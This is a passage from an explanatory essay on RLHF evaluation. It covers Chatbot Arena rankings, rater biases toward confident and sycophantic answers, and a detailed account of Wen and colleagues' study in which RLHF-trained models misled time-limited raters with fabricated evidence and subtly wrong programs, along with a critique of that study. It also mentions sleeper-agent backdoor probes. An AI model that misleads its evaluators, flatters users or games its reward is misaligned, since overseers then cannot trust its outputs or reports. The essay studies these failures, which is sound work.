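They turn votes into a ranking by rating each model with the Bradley–Terry model, which also links reward-model scores to human choices. The ratings account for the strength of a model's opponents, so two models can be ranked even if they have rarely been compared directly.

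Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, which makes the test more varied than a laboratory's list of prompts. They judge the answers by their own standards, without a reference answer. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But a high rating is still evidence of preference, and because the ratings compare models from many developers, they reflect the combined effects of everything that went into each model.

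In August 2024 LMSYS tried to separate some of those effects in *Does style matter?* It wanted to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS adjusted the ranking for response length, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries, and also for markdown (formatting such as headings, lists and bold type). The ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style had a strong effect.

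*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. Arena notes that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. If so, adjusting for tone also removes some real differences in quality from the scores, as adjusting for length can.

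### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version of Llama 4 Maverick rated on Chatbot Arena was a variant tuned for conversation, so its rating was a poor guide to the model Meta released to the public. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labeled data, the variant responded to "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emoji, and never simply answered the question.

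Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and presented that figure as an error rate. This overstates what the review shows, because careful people often disagree about which answer is better. In the MultiPref data, two screened experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs of answers.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem was wider than one model. A few large developers could test many variants privately, publish the best one and withdraw the others. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

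The highest score among many variants tends to overstate that variant's quality, even when all the variants are equally good. For example, if 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The platform responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. According to The Decoder, the platform also disputed that testing more variants automatically brings an advantage. It argued that the effect of luck in the example fades as the released model collects new votes, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

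That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but the variants may also truly differ in how much voters like them. Choosing the top one then selects for whatever voters reward, including length and layout. New votes won't correct this, because they come from people with the same tastes. The process is much like keeping the answer that a reward model scores highest out of 27, except that the public does the scoring. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the platform's reply did not address this incentive, and that withdrawing the other scores hides useful information about how well each developer is doing.

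Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

Arena disputed a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of the gap seems to come from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

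### Rising standards among voters

Arena's records also show that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

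The researchers also found the increase when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they controlled for prompt language, content and difficulty. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Voters became less willing to accept either answer, but their views on which was better did not change.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers found that the Elo scores of their distilled models were closer together than those of comparable prompted models in an earlier experiment. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that crowdworkers had since become used to better models.

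A before-and-after study can avoid this problem by having people judge both models in the same period. If approval fell by 1.71 points a month for an unchanged model, a team that rated its SFT model in January and its RLHF model in June would understate the improvement by eight to nine points.

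## What raters reward besides correctness

Comparisons of chat models record which answer people liked but seldom why. From 2023, several groups of researchers looked for the reasons by making answers more confident or more agreeable and seeing how people judged them. Most of these experiments vary the outputs and leave the training alone, so they can reveal a weakness that RLHF might exploit, but not whether it did. The claim that RLHF makes raters easier to mislead needs four premises:

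1. Raters favor some feature, such as a confident tone, whether or not the answer is right.
2. The reward model learns to give outputs with that feature a higher score.
3. Optimizing against the reward model makes the feature more common.
4. As a result, raters approve a larger share of wrong outputs than before.

### Confident answers

The clearest evidence that raters have such a bias comes from an experiment on tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five chat models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some outputs and cautious in others. Crowdworkers were told to check each output on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether it contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

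| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate when the wording was cautious, but at less than a tenth of it (2% against 25%) when the wording was authoritative. The sample was split across five conditions, so each of the researchers' figures rests on only about 60 outputs, and they acknowledge that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased. Still, a gap as wide as the one for authoritative wording is very unlikely to be chance.

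Crowdworkers' general opinion of an answer also seems to affect how accurate they think it is. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Separate accuracy ratings may therefore still partly reflect how much raters like an answer.

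Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that a model can acquire a style people like without gaining knowledge. They trained LLaMA base models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, without using RLHF. In a blinded comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training did change the model's style. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's outputs and 98% of the imitation model's.

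However, Gudibande and colleagues don't report how many of the answers that crowdworkers rated were wrong, and the benchmark used different questions from the ones they rated. The imitation models probably deserved part of their high ratings, since they stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions. The study is good evidence that high ratings can coexist with weak knowledge, but weaker evidence that the crowdworkers missed particular errors. It also shows that a chat model can get a confident tone from imitation alone, without reinforcement learning.

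### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reward it. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed persuasively. The agreeing replies were unusually convincing because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and kept the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model.

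The crowdworkers were not allowed to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those that Anthropic's Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The researchers concede that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. The hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, so a crowdworker who sided with the user on one of those didn't clearly make a mistake.

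The bias looks smaller in ordinary preference data. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human comparisons on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

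Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

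| Human comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena's visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers at Anthropic mostly rewarded agreement with the user where it was appropriate, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalized it where it was inappropriate. Arena's visitors rewarded it most where the user was wrong. So whether raters have this bias depends on who they are and what their task is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if raters choose well, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general when most users in the dataset are right.

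### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Raters' stated reasons are a poor guide to what they respond to. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice to see whether they notice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked why it was better. On four trials per participant, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

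Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When the participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The swap came after participants had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again. They may have forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar texts, or noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. Participants' choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, which is a more direct sign of instability.

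A reward model can average out much of this disagreement if it is random, but the noise may still make the model rely more on superficial features. Wu trained small reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. Reversing 30% raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29.

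### What the reward model learns

A reward model can amplify raters' slight preference for longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied the human comparisons from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but when a reward model trained on those choices scored sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

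The researchers traced this to how the reward model learned. Its predictions for most pairs remained uncertain throughout training, and the pairs it learned to predict confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer had won. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that it had mostly learned to favor length.

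The evidence on sycophancy is less direct because it comes from a reward model. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that trained Claude 2 to score replies to users who stated misconceptions. It scored a deceptive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", which lose partly because they are unhelpful. The deceptive reply usually lost to a correction with an explanation, though it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Anthropic had trained the reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference for deceptive replies came from people.

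### When optimization strengthens a bias

Length is also the clearest example of amplification. When Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On a set of technical questions, 53% remained, so length doesn't always account for most of the gain.

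Researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text but won only 48% of the time, so the judges were not simply picking the longer answer. However, no people took part in this test, and an answer can be longer without being wrong.

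Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model should make a model more sycophantic. In the ideal case, where training fully maximizes reward minus the drift penalty, the probability of each answer changes by this rule:

new probability = old probability × e^(score / β) / a constant

Here β is the weight of the drift penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, the model will agree 40% of the time after training with β = 1, and 65% with β = 0.5. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% with β = 1, because a model that almost always corrects the user before training has little sycophancy to amplify.

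Light training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. The highest scores matter most under heavy training, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

Whether the averages favor agreement depends in turn on the raters, but the averages can favor corrections even if raters choose agreement more than half the time. The reward model fits the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten equally common corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time against nine of them, but only 10% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The nine mild preferences add up to 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 in log-odds and the strong one subtracts 2.2, so the reward model will score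 corrections higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a user who is wrong. For each factual prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports the amplification premise, but only for a minority of prompts.

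It may also help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had found with Claude 2's reward model. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on writing that the user liked. It already did both before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

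There is only preliminary evidence that RLHF amplifies confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two have different base models and sizes, and Cohere had also tuned Command on human preference scores. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Cohere, call for a test with equivalent base models.

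### Whether raters then make more mistakes

Even if training amplifies a bias, raters won't necessarily make more mistakes. The same training might make a model confident mainly when it is right, or raters might learn to discount a tone they hear from every chatbot. The experiment on tone comes closest to supporting the claim that they do make more mistakes. Crowdworkers reported about half as many factual errors when the models sounded authoritative, although the researchers found no fewer. But the models sounded that way because of a hidden instruction, and training may not change their tone as much. Wen and colleagues tested the claim directly in 2024.

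## The 2024 test of whether RLHF misleads time-limited raters

Much of the evidence that confident or agreeable answers mislead people came from models that researchers had instructed to sound that way. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model more misleading without such instructions. They trained models on two hard tasks with known correct answers, then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Raters approved more of the outputs from after RLHF, although hardly any more were correct, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. The study, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, used about 150 hours of human evaluation.

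### The hypothesis

The researchers were looking for what they call "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that its outputs are right without getting better at being right. They contrast it with "I-Sophistry", which researchers produce intentionally. Sharma and colleagues did so by telling a model to deceive people, and others have trained models to write flawed code.

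The researchers distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an output is correct, the human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward is the automatic score that reinforcement learning maximizes. Because the training reward misses some of the same errors people miss, it can rise without the oracle reward. For the model to mislead people, the human reward must rise too, which is less certain. During training the model gets only the automatic score, so it may learn a trick that scores well with the reward model but looks absurd to a person, like the misspelled gymnastics summary from 2020.

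If U-Sophistry occurs, approval should rise by more than correctness, and raters should make more mistakes, especially by approving wrong outputs.

### Two tasks with answer keys

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A passage averages about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Each question originally had four options, and three to five people answered it without a time limit to determine which was right. Wen and colleagues kept the right option and the most tempting wrong one, so a model that guesses is right half the time. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

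The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems have an average of 34 tests.

Both "before" models were SFT models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024. For question answering, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 on 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference programs. Reinforcement learning with PPO then started from these same models, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than InstructGPT's did.

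### What the models were rewarded for

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model had learned from 8,525 verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, given by people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. The general reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who asked about whatever they liked. The general version is closer to how developers train a chatbot, but the task-specific version gives the model a better chance of learning the task from human feedback.

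For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, their raters mostly judged a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest APPS tests, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted a test as simpler if more of the SFT model's programs passed it.

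Strictly speaking, this is reinforcement learning from simulated human feedback. The researchers measured how well the rule matched their raters' verdicts using correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The rule's correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation for correctness was 0.49, so the rule predicted the raters' verdicts better than correctness did.

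### The raters and their pay

For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. They had each person judge ten practice arguments and kept 35 people, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with any argument the model produced. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten after a similar trial. They dropped people who had cheated, for example by submitting reasons that read like ChatGPT output, or had been very careless.

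This screening makes the result more impressive, because it removed some of the people who would have been easiest to mislead.

Raters had 3 minutes for each question and could consult the passage. The students had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. The interface prevented them from copying the code, to make it harder to ask ChatGPT about it. Nobody told the raters which model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. They may still have noticed differences in style, so the comparison was only partially blinded, but they had little reason to favor one style over another.

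Raters could say they were unsure, or that they were 75% or 100% confident an output was right or wrong. Being 75% confident that it was right counted as approval, so a rater who moved from "unsure" to that rating on a wrong answer added a false positive, even though their opinion may have changed only slightly.

Correct verdicts on questions earned $3, and others $1.50. The students' pay also depended on their confidence:

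| Student's verdict on a program | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Suppose a student thinks a program has a 60% chance of being wrong. Declaring it wrong with full confidence earns $5.80 on average (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1), the 75% option earns $3.20, and "unsure" earns $2. A student who only wanted to maximize pay would always claim full confidence. Wen and colleagues set the rates this way to discourage "unsure", and they warn that the confidence levels shouldn't be treated as true probabilities. The same scheme applied to both models, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

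### What changed after RLHF

The results were similar with all three training rewards.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
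| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in false-positive rate | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The question-answering task was hard for both the model and the raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and could not reproduce its result in one setting after restoring heavily truncated inputs and making other changes. They put the model's correctness with the general reward at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, which is about what guessing would give. Raters did only somewhat better than guessing on the SFT model's answers. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing and were wrong 58.5% of the time.

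The approval and error rates together show where the extra approvals came from. Approving a wrong output raises both rates, while approving a right output that a rater would otherwise have rejected raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness doesn't change, then

rise in wrong outputs approved, as a share of all outputs = (rise in approval rate + rise in error rate) / 2

This calculation is not in the paper. For programming, it gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. Raters approved correct programs about as often as before. With the general reward, approvals of wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8, so raters became worse at judging both.

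The calculation also covers all of the models' wrong outputs, while the published false-positive rates cover only questions both models got wrong. Both approaches support the main finding, so it doesn't depend on that restriction.

### How many judgments the rates rest on

Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs for 250 questions in each condition: 100 that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. To estimate approval, correctness and error rates for the whole dataset, they weighted each group by its share of the dataset.

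This design makes the comparison of false-positive rates fairer. If a trained model simply solved the easy problems, its remaining mistakes would all be on hard ones, and raters might miss more of them for that reason alone. Comparing the models on the same failed questions removes this problem. The cost is that each false-positive rate rests on only about 100 questions. (The published percentages don't match whole counts out of exactly 100, so the real numbers must differ somewhat.)

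The paper gives no margins of error for these rates, but a rough calculation, separate from the researchers' own analysis, gives an idea of their size. Suppose each rate comes from 100 outputs with one judgment each, and ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. For the task-specific reward, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.410 × 0.590 / 100 + 0.651 × 0.349 / 100) = 0.068

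Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points, and the other conditions give nearly the same figure.

| | Rise in false-positive rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 24 points | 11 to 38 |
| Questions, general reward | 24 points | 10 to 37 |
| Programming | 18 points | 5 to 32 |

So chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the increases, but their size is quite uncertain. The effect on programming could be anything from slight to very large.

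The total of 150 hours is consistent with the assumption that each output was judged once. At the average times that Wen and colleagues report, judging every output in the main comparisons once would take about 126 hours, and judging each one twice would take about 250.

Ignoring the shared questions probably makes the range too wide, since some questions are hard to judge whichever model answers them. Treating every judgment as independent probably makes it too narrow, because the ten students judged about 50 programs each, and one student's habits could affect a tenth of the programming data.

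### Whether a few raters or less effort could explain it

Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on outputs from before and after RLHF, to check that the increase in errors didn't come from a few easily misled raters. They then used a paired t-test, which calculates how likely an average increase at least this consistent across raters would be if RLHF made no difference.

| | Raters who made more errors after RLHF | p-value |
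|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 71% | 0.003 |
| Questions, general reward | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 90% | 0.049 |

The programming result has a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, because there were only ten raters. But nine of the ten did worse, and if each rater had been equally likely to do better or worse, nine or more would have changed in the same direction only about 2% of the time. The direction of the effect is therefore more secure than the p-value may make it seem.

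These tests cover error rates in general, not false positives specifically. They account for variation between raters but not between training runs. The paper reports on one trained model for each reward, and another run with the same reward might have produced a more or less misleading model.

The researchers also considered whether raters had made less effort with the later model's outputs. The students spent slightly longer on its programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. This is good evidence that they did not make less effort. For questions, raters used the full three minutes with both models, which is weaker evidence because the time limit would have hidden any difference in time spent.

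### An argument that got through

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the raters' reasons for their verdicts. Both models' outputs included made-up evidence for wrong answers, but the SFT model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The SFT model's arguments were also often contradictory, defending one option at the start and the other at the end. The RLHF model's arguments were more consistent, and its mistakes were subtler.

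One question asked how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from full ones, which let anyone read all their articles for free. The right answer was that hybrid journals make some articles free and keep the rest behind a paywall. Both models instead chose the option that hybrid journals use "green" open access and full journals use "gold". Green means authors put copies of their articles in a public archive, and gold means the journal itself makes them free.

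The SFT model wrote that hybrid journals are a mix of gold and green, and mentioned that some of their articles are behind a paywall. Both statements gave the rater reason to doubt the argument. If hybrid journals mix gold and green, being green can't be what distinguishes them from gold journals, and the paywall is the correct answer. The rater noticed the first problem and rejected the argument.

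The RLHF model's argument ran as follows:

1. Hybrid journals allow authors to pay to make an article open access.
2. Because authors can pay, these journals are using green open access.
3. Full open-access journals only allow authors to pay for open access, so they are using gold.

The first step is true. The other two treat the same practice, paying a journal, as green in one case and gold in the other. But each sentence seems to follow from the one before, and the argument never mentions a paywall. The rater approved it with 75% confidence, writing that the logic seemed reasonable but that full certainty would require definitions of green and gold, which was the argument's weak point.

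In another case, both models had to explain why a doctor examined an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. The right answer was that Parks's people have nearly the same anatomy as humans, but both models answered that Parks had an excellent disguise. Both quoted the doctor calling Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being, a quotation that Wen and colleagues count as fabricated. The SFT model's version ended in broken English, and the rater rejected it. The RLHF model's version read smoothly, and the rater wrote that the evidence directly supported the disguise. But a doctor's praise for a healthy human body fits the right answer at least as well.

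### A program that passed the raters' tests

After RLHF, the wrong programs used fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and had more complicated branching, which makes code harder to follow. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students who couldn't find an error by reading the code had to rely on tests, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests.

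One problem gives the heights of a row of evenly spaced points. The program must determine whether two separate parallel lines can pass through all the points, with at least one point on each line.

The SFT model's short program sorted the heights and then handled several cases based on the signs of the lowest and highest. If either was zero, it always output no, which is sometimes wrong. A student noticed, without running the program, that it didn't handle one condition.

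The RLHF model's program had many nested conditions, and the student who judged it wrote three tests. It passed all three. Yet two of its rules near the top are plainly wrong:

- If there are exactly three points, the program always answers yes. Points with heights 1, 2 and 3 lie on a single sloping line, so the answer should be no.
- If there are more than three points and the first two have the same height, it always answers no. Points with heights 0, 0, 1 and 1 lie on two horizontal lines, so the answer should be yes.

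Either of these small inputs would have revealed that the program was wrong. The raters' verdicts were misleading in this case. The RLHF model's program passed 32.6% of the full set of APPS tests and the SFT model's passed 58.1%, but the student's tests made the RLHF model's program look better.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the students' tests resembled the easy tests used as the training reward, so the same behavior worked on both without the model having to predict what students would try. Either way, the behavior carried over from the automatic reward to real people, as the hypothesis required. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate how this could happen, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake was.

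### Training on the right answers instead

A control experiment in the appendix replaced the training reward with the oracle reward. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose in both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. The students became more confident about programs, and their confidence matched correctness better. On questions, raters answered "unsure" more often because the new reward did not train the model to improve its arguments.

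Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. They also take the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. The comparison is fairly clean for programming, because the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. Requiring a program to pass every test removed most of the advantage of looking right on easy inputs.

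The control is less informative about question answering because it changed two things at once, rewarding the right answer and ignoring the argument. A reward for persuasive writing might make wrong answers more convincing even if it came from careful judges who were usually right. To separate this effect from that of judges' mistakes, researchers would need a third reward that also scored arguments but was rarely wrong about which answer was correct.

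Developers also couldn't generally use the control as a remedy, because an oracle reward requires an answer key for every training question. They turn to human feedback mainly for tasks that don't have one.

### Looking for deception inside the model

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Earlier work had used probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A probe in that work separated bad outputs from good ones with a score of 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. On the RLHF model's programs, the best probe Wen and colleagues could train did little better than guessing.

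They conclude that methods that catch intended deception may miss unintended deception. The failure may also mean that there was no deception to detect. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which probably leaves a clear internal trace. The RLHF model may have had only one way of writing programs, which sometimes gave correct results and sometimes incorrect ones that looked fine. The study's title describes models that "learn to mislead", but the study measured the effect on raters, which would be the same if the model had nothing like an intention to mislead.

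### Limits the researchers concede

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, questions about long passages and self-contained coding puzzles. They expect similar results for open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, because people's judgments are imperfect there too, but they did not test this. People also make many mistakes on both of the tested tasks. In the comparisons, raters approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before reinforcement learning, so there were already many errors for training to exploit.

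The researchers did not vary the raters' ability or the time allowed. Three minutes is too short to read a whole passage, so raters had to search for the relevant part or trust the quotations in the argument. With an hour per question, raters might have caught most of the invented evidence. However, the researchers note that people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute on a judgment, which is less time than the study allowed.

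Raters also judged only whether an output was correct. More detailed feedback, such as marking each claim or each part of a program separately, might be harder to exploit, because a rater would have to assess the faulty step itself instead of relying on a general impression.

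## The re-examination of the 2024 test and its authors' reply

Wen and colleagues concede limits in their tasks and raters, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025. It then appeared in the 2026 Blogposts Track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which had published the original paper a year earlier. ICLR introduces the track by pointing to a "reproducibility crisis" in machine learning.

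The critics had planned to repeat the study with AI feedback instead of human feedback, and began to doubt it only when they ran its code. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they dispute that Wen and colleagues observed it in a standard RLHF pipeline.

### A model that nearly always answered B

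When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trained the question-answering model with the original code, it ended up choosing the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then tested the SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released, and it answered B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this.

If the right answer is B half of the time, a model that always answers B will be right half of the time. That fits the correctness of about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. Always answering B is probably more a symptom than a cause, since a model with no good way to choose does no worse by always picking the same letter. This habit led the critics to check how much of each story the model was given.

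### Who had the story

| | Access to the story |
|---|---|
| Model in training | About the first 482 tokens |
| Both reward models | None |
| Raters in the final test | All of it, for three minutes |
| People who set the answer key | All of it, with no time limit |

The stories average about 5,000 tokens, so the model typically received about a tenth of a story. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but it could have taken in 8.5 times as much text as the code allowed, which is most of an average story.

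To find out how much this mattered, the critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the right answer. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It seems capable enough to judge this, since it chose the right answer from the full story for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions.

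Those figures put a rough ceiling on how accurate the model could become. Suppose it correctly answered every validation question that the shortened story settles, which is 13.6% of them, and guessed on the rest:

13.6% + (86.4% / 2) = 56.8%

The model's accuracy started at about 52%, so even perfect use of the text would have raised it by only about five points. The possible gain may be somewhat larger, because an incomplete story can still make one option more likely. Even so, the setup would produce nearly flat accuracy whatever the reward.

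The reward models received even less information. For each output, they were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. The general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, may have been excellent at judging ordinary chat, but it could not check an answer about a story it had not been given.

### Why sounding right was the only way to gain

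The question about the doctor and the alien Parks illustrates how these two faults could work together. Suppose the doctor's examination comes after the cut:

1. The model has no access to the scene, so it picks an answer by habit or by guessing.
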